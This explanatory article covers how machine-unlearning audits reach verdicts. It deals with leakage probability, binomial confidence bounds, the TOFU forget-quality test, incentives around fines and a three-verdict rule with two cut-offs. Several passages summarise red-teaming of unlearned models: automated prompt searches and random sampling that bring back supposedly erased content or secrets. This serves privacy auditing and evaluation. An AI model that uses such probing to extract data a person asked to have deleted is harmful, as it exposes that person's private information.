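# Verdicts in unlearning audits: vulnerability found, inconclusive or no vulnerability, and how the cut-offs are chosen

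## What an unlearning audit measures

Machine unlearning means altering a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. Whatever a model learned from a record stays in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, even after the record is deleted from the company's files. Retraining the model from scratch without the record would work, but for a large model this is too expensive to repeat for every request. Developers therefore use cheaper procedures that edit the existing parameters, but most of these procedures come with no proof that the content is gone. In an unlearning audit, an auditor queries the altered model, looks for the content that should be missing and reports a result. Depending on the audit, the result may be a pass or fail, a list of failures or a number. A few audits allow an inconclusive result.

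Researchers use MUSE-News, a collection of news articles, to test unlearning in language models. One harmless example is an article reporting that bus route 666 to Hel, a seaside town in Poland, would be renumbered 669. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) applied three unlearning methods to a model that had learned the article, then asked each altered model for the new number. Under greedy decoding, where a model always picks its most probable next word, none of the three gave it. One returned a disclaimer about external websites, and another returned the opening of a prayer. The researchers then allowed some randomness in the choice of words and drew 64 answers from each model. Each model gave 669 at least once.

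In image generators, unlearning usually targets a concept, such as a character or an art style, and is usually called concept erasure. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict goal. Once a developer has erased Mickey Mouse, for example, the generator should never produce an image that contains any representation of him, whatever the prompt. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested seven erasure methods on 33 concepts, with about 10,000 prompts per concept, and reported the share of images in which the concept still appeared.

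### Who commissions an audit

The legal pressure comes largely from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, this right applies to the model as well as the training set unless the model counts as anonymous. In one of its examples, a model for insurers produces outputs that reveal the financial settlement of a claimant's case, and the developer must in principle offer a remedy. The CNIL advises developers of generative models to set up an internal procedure for such requests and to query the model with carefully selected prompts, so the developer audits its own model. If the tests find nothing but cannot rule out that the model memorised the data, the CNIL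 recommends telling the person so.

A regulator can also be the auditor. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) note that European authorities may inspect AI systems and impose penalties. They argue that such inspections matter because unlearning makes a model less accurate, which gives its operator a motive to skimp on it, and because the people who asked for deletion cannot see whether it took place. They cite Everalbum and Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after explicit requests to delete it. Tools for this work are still immature. In *PANAME* (2025), the CNIL and its partners announced a shared software library for privacy tests on AI models, since the published techniques were scattered, experimental and without a common standard. The CNIL invited outside organisations to try the library in its *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026).

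An audit's result can have legal consequences. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is "insignificant", given all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR does not apply to a model's operation if that operation involves no personal data. *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists remedies ranging from a fine to the erasure of the whole training set or the model itself. Most published audits have no such consequences, because academic researchers run them to compare unlearning methods.

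### From probes to a verdict

An audit has five steps, and a choice at any of them can change the outcome. The auditor first chooses the probes, which are the test inputs or procedures to apply to the altered model. Moon and colleagues had a language model write their prompts. Xue and colleagues had a group of language-model agents propose new kinds of probe, run them and revise them based on the results. The auditor then samples outputs, choosing how many to draw for each probe and how much randomness to allow.

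A detector, which can be a classifier, another model or a person, then decides whether each output is a leak, meaning that it contains the content the model was supposed to forget. For text, Reisizadeh and colleagues used word overlap with the correct answer, similarity of meaning, and a second language model as judge, among other methods. For cartoon characters, Moon and colleagues used a model that processes both images and text, which classified 83.2% of their test images correctly. The auditor then counts the leaks and states a verdict.

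Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, carried out all five steps on a scale small enough to check completely. They trained language models on fictitious 16-character secrets and then trained the models to refuse to reveal them. This tested refusal rather than unlearning, but the audit has the same form. Combining eight variants of each of four prompt components gave 4,096 prompts per secret. The detector searched each output for the secret, in plain or lightly encoded form. A model with any leak was judged "unsafe" and a model with none "safe", while an incomplete check would have counted as "unknown". They ran the whole check twice, first with prompts in groups of eight and then one at a time. One of the 48 model-secret pairs went from unsafe to safe.

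If grouping the prompts differently can reverse a verdict, the verdict needs a declared scope that specifies the prompts, the auditor's access (queries only, or the parameters too), the sampling, the detector and the number of tests. Without a declared scope, "no leak found" is close to meaningless, because an auditor can always reach that verdict by testing very little.

### Three meanings of "leakage probability"

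Suppose a developer believes it has removed Mickey Mouse from an image generator, but 3 of 100 generated images show him. The observed share of leaks is 3%. For one of those three images, the detector returned a detector score of 0.9, which is its confidence about that single image. After seeing these results, the auditor may be 99% sure that the erasure failed, which is a degree of belief about the model. People loosely call all of these numbers the leakage probability. Strictly, leakage probability is the chance that one output leaks, for stated prompts and a stated sampling method, and the 3% is an estimate of it.

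The share and the score are easy to confuse because some metrics combine them. Reisizadeh and colleagues define leak@k as the expected score of the worst output among k. If the detector returns only 0 or 1, leak@k is the probability that at least one of k outputs leaks. If the detector returns a graded score, such as the fraction of overlapping words, a leak@k of 0.4 may mean that the worst output in every batch has 40% overlap and no output gives the content away. To estimate the probability of a leak, someone must first choose the score at which an output counts as a leak.

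How strongly an auditor should believe that a model leaks depends partly on how likely a leak seemed beforehand, which no count of outputs can supply. Suppose a model either never leaks or leaks in 5% of its outputs, and an auditor finds no leak in 100 outputs. If the model does leak, the probability of this result is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An auditor who started at even odds should now believe with probability 0.6% that the model leaks. With the same data, an auditor who started out 99% sure of a leak, perhaps because the same method had failed on every similar model, should still put the probability at 37%.

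For a single prompt p, Feng and Stiller write the leakage probability as

q(p) = Pr[ J(M(p; r)) = 1 ],

where r stands for the random choices made in sampling, M(p; r) is the output that results, and J is the detector, with value 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise. Greedy decoding involves no random choices, so q(p) is then either 0 or 1. For a set of m prompts an auditor can report the average, (q(p₁) + … + q(pₘ))/m, or the maximum, the largest q(p) in the set. Moon and colleagues' share of images estimates an average. Certification in Feng and Stiller's sense concerns the maximum: every prompt in the declared set must stay at or below the allowed level.

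The average and maximum leak rates across prompts can differ greatly. In Feng and Stiller's one-at-a-time check, 30 pairings leaked, and in 13 of them at most seven of the 4,096 prompts brought out the secret. If seven prompts do so, the average is 0.17% and the maximum is 100%. The average is the better guide to what ordinary users will encounter, while the maximum is the better guide to what someone with the right prompt can obtain.

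The chance of finding a leak also rises with the number of outputs sampled. If one output leaks with probability q, then at least one of k independent outputs leaks with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. At q = 1%, this probability is 9.6% for 10 outputs, 47% for 64 and 63% for 100. At q = 0.1%, it is 9.5% for 100 outputs and 63% for 1,000. So a finding that 669 appeared somewhere among 64 answers could come from a model that gives the number constantly or from one that gives it once in a hundred tries. An auditor needs to know how many of the 64 answers leaked to tell the two apart.

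### What a clean run rules out

The observed share of outputs that leak is only an estimate of the leakage probability, and a poor one when there are few outputs. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, therefore proposed that auditors of language models report the exact binomial upper bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. This bound is the largest leakage probability that is still plausible given the data. If S of n outputs leak, the auditor raises the assumed leakage probability q until the chance of seeing S leaks or fewer falls to 5%. That value of q is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 7.6% for 3 leaks in 100 outputs. To find the lower bound, the auditor lowers q until the chance of seeing S leaks or more falls to 5%, which gives 0.8% for the same data.

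If each output leaks with probability q, the chance of n clean outputs is (1 − q)^n. When an audit finds no leaks, setting this chance equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for large n.

| Outputs, none of them a leak | 95% upper bound on leakage probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

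If none of 100 sampled outputs leaks, the 95% upper bound on the leakage probability is 2.95%. At that probability, a user who drew 100 more outputs would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. The "95%" in the bound means that, over many audits, bounds computed this way are at or above the true value at least 95% of the time. It is not the auditor's degree of belief about this particular model.

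The formula assumes that each output is an independent draw, unaffected by earlier outputs. An image generator run a hundred times from the same random seed returns the same image each time. The auditor then has only one independent draw, so the correct bound is 95%.

It also rests on a probe set that the auditor fixed before looking at any outputs. An auditor who drops awkward prompts, or rewrites them until a run comes out clean, can collect 100 clean outputs from a model that leaks often. Adapting prompts to draw out leaks, as Xue and colleagues' agents do, is a good way to find failures. But if the search finds none, the formula gives no percentage, because there is no stated set of prompts for the percentage to describe.

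Even with a fixed set, the bound applies to the average leak probability, not the maximum, unless the auditor samples each prompt many times. If the auditor samples one output from each of 100 prompts and finds no leaks, the probability of that result is the product of the terms 1 − q(pᵢ). This product never exceeds (1 − average)^100, so 2.95% is still a valid bound on the average. But each prompt was tried only once, so the bound for any single prompt is 95%. The claim extends to a larger declared set only if the tested prompts were randomly selected from it. Feng and Stiller calculate that if 256 prompts drawn at random from 4,096 are all clean, as many as 46 prompts in the full set could still leak, at 95% confidence.

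### Two errors, and the model that never saw the data

An auditor who wrongly calls a leaking model clean harms the person whose data stay in it, while a false alarm may lead to a fine or unnecessary retraining for the developer. The auditor can limit false clean verdicts by clearing a model only when the upper bound on its leakage probability lies below some cut-off. If the detector is accurate, a model whose leakage probability exceeds the cut-off will then pass at most 5% of the time. But this rule can also keep a clean model from passing. With 100 outputs and a cut-off of 1%, even a model that never leaks cannot pass, because the smallest upper bound it can achieve is 2.95%. Some audits keep a third verdict, inconclusive, for this situation.

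A "clean" model is hard to define because even a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten can give the correct answer. In the bus example, Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested a retrained reference, a model trained by the same procedure without that data. Under greedy decoding it produced a meaningless string of codes, but one of its 64 sampled answers gave the new route number as 669. It had not been trained on the article, but a number just above 666 is presumably easy to guess. By the standard of this reference, an unlearned model that occasionally answers 669 has not necessarily retained anything from the article. However, training the reference requires the same retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

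Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour, for instance from how confidently it predicts a record, whether the record was in the training data. It can therefore compare models even when they don't output the content. Results are usually summarised by the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. The AUC is the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen forgotten record a higher score than a randomly chosen record the model never saw. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so after successful unlearning the AUC should be near 0.5. The AUC can't replace a leakage probability, because a model can carry a detectable trace of a record that it will never reproduce, and it can produce a fact that it picked up from some other source.

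The strictest comparison is (ε, δ)-unlearning, which applies to the unlearning procedure rather than to a single model it produces. Because training involves chance, unlearning and retraining can each produce a range of models. For any set of models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. When δ = 0, the probabilities must be identical at ε = 0, but can differ by up to about 10% at ε = 0.1 and by up to a factor of about 2.7 at ε = 1.

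Lin and colleagues point out that an auditor cannot observe ε and has to infer it. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) does this by randomly choosing which batches of data a model will learn and then unlearn and which it will never see, then using membership inference to guess which were which. The more the guesses beat chance, the larger ε must be, and the test limits the probability of a false alarm to a level chosen in advance. The test often put ε above 50 for methods without a formal guarantee. For methods with one, it returned very small lower bounds, which are consistent with the guarantee but do not prove it.

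If retrained models leak with probability p, averaged over the randomness in training, then (ε, δ)-unlearned models leak with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. For example, if p is 1%, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the limit is 1.1%. If ε is 50 instead, the formula allows any leak probability.

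## The case for a two-way verdict: pass or fail

Someone who asks a company to delete her data wants to know whether it did. The company has either met its duty or not, and a regulator who investigates must either act or close the case. If a developer cannot rule out that its model memorised her record, the CNIL recommends telling her so, but the developer still has to decide whether to retrain. If the audit ends without a yes or a no, someone else has to decide, usually with less technical knowledge than the auditor.

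Another argument for a two-way verdict is that an inconclusive option can weaken fines as a deterrent. Fines for failed audits counter an operator's motive to skimp on unlearning. If some audits that would have ended in a fine end as inconclusive instead, and that verdict has no consequences, the expected fine drops and skimping becomes more profitable.

This argument works only if doubtful cases count as failures. If a two-way scheme counts them as passes, an operator gains more from doubt than it would under three verdicts, because it receives a pass instead of an inconclusive verdict.

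### Inspections and fines

Lin and colleagues built an economic model of compliance that quantifies the incentive argument. Every audit in their model has one of two outcomes, though they don't compare verdict schemes. The operator chooses ε, the parameter from (ε, δ)-unlearning, where a smaller ε means more thorough deletion and a less accurate AI model. The auditor chooses m, the number of inspections. Neither knows the other's choice in advance.

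Each inspection is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the AI model never learned the deleted data, and the alternative is that it learned them and then went through unlearning. The auditor can raise a false alarm, with probability F, or miss a failure to delete, with probability M. By the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, the probability that a retrained model passes the test, 1 − F, is at most e^ε times the probability that an unlearned model passes, M, plus δ. Rearranging gives

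M ≥ ξ · e^(−ε), where ξ = 1 − δ − F.

In practice δ is tiny and F is usually 5% or less, so ξ is close to 1. With ξ = 1, an inspection misses at least 90% of the time at ε = 0.1 and at least 37% of the time at ε = 1.

Lin and colleagues then apply a zero-tolerance rule, which they describe as common among regulators: the operator passes only if it passes every inspection. They assume that the inspections are independent and that the auditor has the best possible test, with M equal to its lower bound. The probability that the operator fails is then

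Detect(m, ε) = 1 − ξ^m · e^(−mε).

With ξ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 9.5% for one inspection, 63% for ten and 95% for thirty. At ε = 1, it reaches 95% after three inspections.

An operator that fails pays a fine and must redo the unlearning to a minimum standard, which the simulations set at ε = 0.1. In some simulations, one inspection costs 1 and the fine is 20. Solving the equations with those values, for an operator that must delete 2% of its training data, gives ε ≈ 0.084 as the operator's best choice and an average of 6.2 inspections as the auditor's. If half of the failed audits instead ended as inconclusive, and the operator then had to redo the unlearning but paid no fine, the effect would be the same as cutting the fine to 10. The operator's best choice would become ε ≈ 0.15, which is worse than the minimum standard, and the auditor, who counts fines as revenue in this model, would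 cut back to an average of 2.7 inspections.

Lin and colleagues also find that fines and inspections have diminishing returns. When fines are high and deletion requests are numerous, the auditor can inspect less as requests increase, because the operator responds to more requests with weaker unlearning, which is easier to detect. Announcing the number of inspections in advance always raises the auditor's overall payoff, but an auditor who cares mostly about revenue and costs will then inspect less and accept weaker deletion.

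However, the detection formula gives rates that are too high. The definition of unlearning also limits how often an unlearned model can fail a test, to at most e^ε · F + δ. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and ε = 1, that limit is 13.6%, but the formula gives 65%. Lin and colleagues state both limits but base the formula on only one. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off function that combines them and gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for each false-alarm rate. For these values, that lowest rate is 86%.

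This limit applies to the whole audit, however many inspections it includes, because all the tests that an auditor runs on one AI model amount to one large test of that model. If the audit would fail a retrained model 5% of the time, it can fail a model with ε = 1 at most 13.6% of the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same model may have correlated errors and leave the problem to future work.

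Zero tolerance also multiplies false alarms. If each of ten independent inspections has a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly retrained model fails the audit 40% of the time. The main analysis avoids this by setting ξ to 1, although Lin and colleagues report that their main conclusions hold for other values. Oddly, any ε above 0 also counts as non-compliance. The operator who chose an ε of 0.084 in the example does better than the minimum standard but still fails about 40% of audits. The experiments don't settle any of this because they measured how unlearning affects the error of a small digit classifier trained on 1,000 images, not how often an auditor catches poor unlearning.

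The incentive argument still holds despite these problems, because it depends only on worse unlearning failing more often and on failure being expensive. But enforcement is less binary in practice than the argument implies. Lin and colleagues cite figures showing that only 1.3% of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to fines. Several authorities issued reprimands instead, even where they had confirmed non-compliance.

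### TOFU's forget-quality test

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gave language-model researchers a pass mark of their own. Its benchmark is built on 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, written by a language model. The researchers trained other models on this material. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which means 40, 200 or 400 questions. The retrained reference is a model that learned only about the remaining authors.

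For each question, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio. This is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, both adjusted for length. For the question of which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in, the correct answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. A model that retains information about her should have a low ratio. In *Nullify* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, the ratios of a model that still retained information about the authors peaked near 0.57, compared with about 0.90 for the retrained reference.

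Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference. For every value x, the test takes the share of questions with a ratio of at most x in each model. D is the largest difference between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a D at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions in each set, it is roughly 2e^(−nD²), an approximation that also appears in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026). A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of a difference.

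Maini and colleagues read a high p-value as strong forgetting, though almost none of the models they tested reached 0.05. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) made this a rule by counting any p-value above 0.05 as successful unlearning. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) uses the same rule and justifies it by the size of the dataset, 4,000 questions. But those 4,000 questions are the whole TOFU dataset, and the test covers only the questions to be forgotten, at most 400 in the standard versions. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) takes a higher p-value to mean "more complete forgetting".

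Researchers still use the test. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared software framework for unlearning research, lists forget quality among its privacy metrics, and *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) takes the metric from that framework and reports it alongside others. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.05 as the threshold for indistinguishability. *Nullify* reports p-values of 0.96 and 0.58 and concludes that its method restores indistinguishability from the retrained model.

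The test has an advantage over counting leaks because it can expose a model that has only learned to refuse. Turani and colleagues built such a model as a comparison by instructing it to refuse any question about a forgotten author. The model still gave the true answers a high probability, and it failed the test with a p-value of 0.003 on 40 questions.

### Why a p-value above 0.05 is not a pass

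A p-value above 0.05 means that the test did not find a difference, which may be because there is none or because the samples were too small to detect it. Maini and colleagues give the formula for the critical value, the gap above which the test finds a difference. At the 0.05 level, with n questions in each sample, it is about 1.36 · √(2/n). The table applies this formula to a gap of 0.20.

| Questions in each sample | Critical value | p-value for a gap of 0.20 | Usual reading |
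|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.82 | Pass |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Pass |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 | Fail |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 | Fail |

The same gap passes easily with 40 questions and fails by a wide margin with 400, which gives an operator who wants to pass a reason to ask for a small test.

This problem shows up in TOFU's results. Maini and colleagues ran the test on a language model that had never been trained on any of the fictitious authors, so it had nothing to forget. Its p-value was 0.003 on 400 questions, 0.03 on 200 and 0.165 on 40, so it passed only the smallest test. The p-values imply that the gap between the model and the reference was about 0.13 on 400 questions, 0.15 on 200 and 0.25 on 40, so the gap was largest on the one test the model passed.

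The reference had learned about other fictitious authors and the untrained model had not, so the two models did behave differently, and these failures were not false alarms in the statistical sense. But the difference had nothing to do with retained data.

Later results follow the same pattern. On a one-billion-parameter model, Turani and colleagues' method got a p-value of 0.77 with 40 questions and 0.0014 with 200. They attribute the drop partly to harder unlearning and partly to the larger sample. The gaps were about 0.15 and 0.19, so the p-value fell 550-fold while behaviour changed only slightly. In *Nullify*, the p-values of 0.96 and 0.58 correspond to nearly identical gaps, 0.05 on 200 questions and 0.055 on 400. The result with 400 questions looks much weaker mainly because the test was twice as large.

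The test also assumes independent samples, but both models answer the same questions, and a question that is easy to guess tends to be easy for both. This makes the gap smaller than it would be for independent samples, so passing is even easier. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality also depends heavily on whether the test uses the original answers or paraphrases.

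Some models pass for the wrong reason. Maini and colleagues warned that a model reduced to gibberish might match the reference, because it gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities. They therefore report the model's general usefulness alongside forget quality. Turani and colleagues found a model that passed with a p-value of 0.58 although its output had largely broken down.

Their own method changes the model's internal activity while it is answering but leaves the parameters untouched, so anyone with access to the parameters can recover the original model. A p-value of 0.77 therefore cannot show that the method has deleted anything, and at most supports a verdict explicitly limited to queries.

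### Fixing the sample size in advance

A defender of pass or fail can answer that the problem is badly designed tests, and that the auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap matters and then use enough questions to detect it. A test's power is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. By a standard normal approximation, a test with 200 questions in each sample would detect a true gap of 0.20 at least about 90% of the time. Detecting a true gap of 0.10 as reliably would take about 800 questions per sample, twice as many as in TOFU's largest forget set.

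This is an improvement because operators can no longer pass by choosing a small test, results from different audits become comparable, and a pass means the audit would probably have detected a gap of the stated size. But the auditor now has to justify the size of gap that matters, which is itself a cut-off.

A test with high power also fails models for harmless differences. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, trained an image classifier and tried several ways of making it forget ten images. They also retrained it from scratch without those images, using either a different batch size (the number of images processed at a time) or half as many training steps. The retrained models could not have retained anything from the ten images, yet three of the four tests for exact equality rejected them every time. Even when a small difference (ε = 0.1) was allowed,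 the model with fewer training steps failed every time and the one with the different batch size failed 40% of the time, while three approximate unlearning methods failed at most 10% of the time.

Ribero and colleagues propose testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. Both honestly retrained models passed this test, and three of the four approximate methods failed it. But the test's null hypothesis is still that the unlearning worked, so a small sample again favours the operator. The test is also lenient, since a model passes if it is even slightly closer to the retrained model than to the original.

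A powerful test can still miss that a model has kept the data of someone who asked for deletion. Suppose unlearning removes everything about 19 of 20 authors but nothing about the last one. Her 20 questions are 5% of the 400, so they can move the curve by at most 0.05. The critical value is 0.10, so the model passes with all her data still in it. Testing her 20 questions separately raises the critical value to 0.43, and rewording them to get a larger sample adds little independent information.

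With a two-way verdict, an auditor who has too little data to reach the required power must still choose pass or fail. A pass rewards the operator for a weak test, while a fail penalises it for the auditor's lack of data. Equivalence testing would still fail the operator here, because it is designed to put the burden of proof on the operator.

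## The case for three verdicts

A third verdict lets an auditor report that there is too little data, but having only two verdicts also causes problems when there is plenty. Suppose a leakage probability of 1% is tolerable and 5% is not, and an auditor draws 181 outputs and fails any model with five or more leaks. A model that leaks in 1% of its outputs will then fail 3.6% of the time, and one that leaks in 5% will pass 4.9% of the time. Both error rates are acceptable by the usual standards, but a model that leaks in 2.5% of its outputs will fail 47% of the time. Someone who reads only "pass" or "fail" can't tell that this model's verdict was close to a coin toss.

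In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues for three verdicts, but for AI agents rather than unlearning. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent's success varies from run to run, so a single success or failure may be due to chance. Bhardwaj computes a confidence interval for the success rate and returns pass, fail or inconclusive, where inconclusive means that the auditor needs more runs.

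No published unlearning audit seems to combine the labels "vulnerability found", "inconclusive" and "no vulnerability" with numeric cut-offs on leakage probability. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) probably has the closest published rule, which calls a method inconclusive when it passes for some random seeds and fails for others. Anyone who wants a rule with all three labels and numeric cut-offs has to build it from standard statistical methods.

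### The rule with two cut-offs

The assembled rule has four steps:

1. Before drawing any outputs, the auditor writes down the declared scope, including the number of outputs, and a lower and an upper cut-off.
2. The auditor draws the outputs and counts the leaks.
3. From the count, the auditor computes one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds on the leakage probability.
4. If the lower bound is above the upper cut-off, the verdict is "vulnerability found". If the upper bound is below the lower cut-off, it is "no vulnerability". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

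Here are four results with cut-offs of 1% and 5%. How anyone would justify those two numbers is a separate matter.

| Leaks | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 2.95% | Inconclusive |
| 0 in 299 | 0% | 0.997% | No vulnerability |
| 3 in 100 | 0.8% | 7.6% | Inconclusive |
| 10 in 100 | 5.5% | 16.4% | Vulnerability found |

The auditor has to choose the cut-offs before seeing the results, because cut-offs chosen afterwards can produce any verdict. With 3 leaks in 100, for example, a lower cut-off of 8% would give a verdict of no vulnerability, and an upper cut-off of 0.5% would give a verdict of vulnerability found. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in language-model agents, registers every statistical test before the evaluation runs. It also includes a power calculation, which shows that with 600 paired queries the main test has a better than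 95% chance of detecting a 30% relative drop in the quantity it measures.

The same applies to the detector score at which an output counts as a leak. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) sets its score thresholds on calibration runs kept separate from the audit runs. Because it tries several thresholds, it makes each confidence bound stricter to keep the chance that any of them is wrong below the stated level.

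The number of outputs determines which verdicts are possible. With 100 outputs, any count from 0 to 9 is inconclusive. The last column of the next table shows how often the rule gives a verdict of "no vulnerability" for a model that leaks in 0.5% of its outputs, which is half the lower cut-off.

| Outputs | Leaks allowed for "no vulnerability" | Leaks needed for "vulnerability found" | Chance of clearing a model that leaks at 0.5% |
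|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Not possible | 10 | 0% |
| 299 | 0 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 63 | 44% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 171 | 92% |

So a clean verdict requires at least 299 outputs, but planning an audit with only 299 is a poor choice. A developer whose model leaks at half the permitted rate would still have a 78% chance of not getting a clean verdict.

In return, serious mistakes become very rare. If a model leaks in 5% of its outputs, about two in ten million audits of 299 outputs will give it a clean verdict.

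An auditor who wants fewer inconclusive results has to draw more outputs, because better statistical methods won't shrink the inconclusive zone much. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which deals with automated checkers of language models' reasoning, compared the exact binomial bound with two alternatives, and neither did better in any of 21 settings. For a fixed number of outputs, the test behind the exact bound is the most powerful one of its kind.

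### Three reasons for an inconclusive result

The auditor may have too few samples, as with 0 leaks in 100 outputs. Drawing more outputs can fix this, under a stopping rule chosen in advance.

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) shows how misleading a small test can be. It reports attacks on three image generators from which unlearning methods had supposedly erased sexual content, using automated searches for prompts that bring it back. The attacks had a 0% success rate on all three models with 100 queries, but average success rates of 8%, 60% and 65% with 10,000. An auditor who stopped at 100 queries and could only choose "pass" or "fail" would probably have passed all three. The binomial bound doesn't cover a search like this, so a longer search can change an inconclusive verdict to "vulnerability found" but never to "no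 vulnerability".

A leakage probability between the cut-offs also produces an inconclusive result. If 30 of 1,000 outputs leak, the bounds are about 2.2% and 4.0%. Drawing more outputs would narrow the bounds but not change the verdict. "Inconclusive" is a bad name for this result, because the auditor has established that the model leaks more often than the lower cut-off allows. Whoever set the cut-offs has to decide whether that is acceptable. The developer can also rerun the unlearning and submit a new model.

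Finally, the test may be invalid or may never have run. The generator may have returned blank images, or the detector may have missed the character in control images that clearly show him. A test can also be invalid for purely statistical reasons. Under the null hypothesis of a sign test, four paired comparisons all point the same way with probability 1/16, or 0.0625, so a test on four pairs can never fail a model at the 0.05 level. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) notes this floor and requires, among other conditions, that a test be capable of rejecting before its screening procedure can certify a choice. More outputs from a broken test are worthless, so the auditor has to repair the test and start again.

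A developer who reads only "inconclusive" can't tell why the audit didn't settle the question. If the verdict is "Inconclusive: 0 leaks in 100 outputs, at least 299 needed", the developer knows to ask for a test with at least 299 outputs. "Inconclusive: the detector failed its control" means that nobody has learned anything about the model yet.

### When both labels fit the same model

A designer can easily define the two firm verdicts so that they overlap. Xue and colleagues count a probing strategy as exposing a failure if the detector flags even one of the resulting outputs. Mansi and colleagues certify an upper limit on how often a generator still produces the concept, so a low limit is a good result even if it isn't zero. Each definition is sensible alone, but a scheme that takes "vulnerable" to mean any leak and "clean" to mean a low rate would give both labels to a model with 3 leaks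 in 3,000 outputs. The upper bound on that model's leak rate is 0.26%, well below 1%.

Feng and Stiller state that, for any allowed leakage probability above zero, a model is both breached and certified exactly when at least one prompt has some chance of producing a leak and no prompt's chance exceeds the allowed level.

One fix is to use zero tolerance for both labels, so that any leak makes a model vulnerable and a model counts as clean only if it can never leak. Sampling can't prove that a model will never leak, however many outputs come back clean. Many language models also can't meet this standard. If a model picks each word at random and gives every word in its vocabulary some probability, it has a tiny chance of writing any short text, including a secret it never saw, so even the retrained reference would fail. Zero tolerance works where the model always gives the same answer to a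 given prompt and the auditor can try every prompt in the scope.

Another repair is to count any confirmed leak as a vulnerability, whatever the leak rate. The auditor then clears a model only if the test finds no leaks and the upper bound on the leak rate is below the cut-off. No model can get both labels, but the result depends heavily on how many outputs the auditor tests. A model that leaks in 0.1% of its outputs has a 74% chance of passing with 299 outputs and a 5% chance with 3,000. As with TOFU's p-values, the operator has a reason to ask for the smallest test available.

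The rule with two cut-offs avoids the overlap by defining both labels in terms of the rate. A lower bound can't exceed the upper bound from the same data, so no result can satisfy both conditions. The drawback is that 3 leaks in 3,000 counts as "no vulnerability" even though the auditor has three leaked pictures of Mickey Mouse. That may be acceptable for a cartoon character, but it probably isn't for a claimant whose financial settlement appears in the leaked text.

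The best fix is to base the verdict on the leakage rate and report every confirmed leak on a separate line. The report would read "no leakage above 1% within the declared scope; three leaks found". This is clumsier than a single label, but the two statements are compatible, and anyone whose data leaked can act on the second.

Two other mistakes can give a model contradictory verdicts. The first is to call a model clean when its upper bound is below the *upper* cut-off, which would take only 59 clean outputs, and vulnerable when its lower bound is above the *lower* cut-off. A model with 30 leaks in 1,000 outputs, and bounds of 2.2% and 4.0%, then gets both labels. The second is to use "vulnerable" for the worst prompt and "clean" for the average over prompts. The cut-offs must apply to the same quantity, and auditors must state it in the declared scope.

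### Where else a middle zone appears

Drug regulators use the same logic for generic medicines. A manufacturer has to show that patients absorb the generic to nearly the same extent as the original. Usually, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. An interval from 85% to 110% shows equivalence, while one from 130% to 150% shows that the drugs differ too much. An interval from 70% to 120% shows neither, usually because the trial was too small.

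Statisticians call this equivalence testing. It reverses the burden of proof, because the null hypothesis is that the drugs differ by more than the margin, and the manufacturer needs data to reject it. The manufacturer therefore can't win approval by running a small trial that fails to find a difference.

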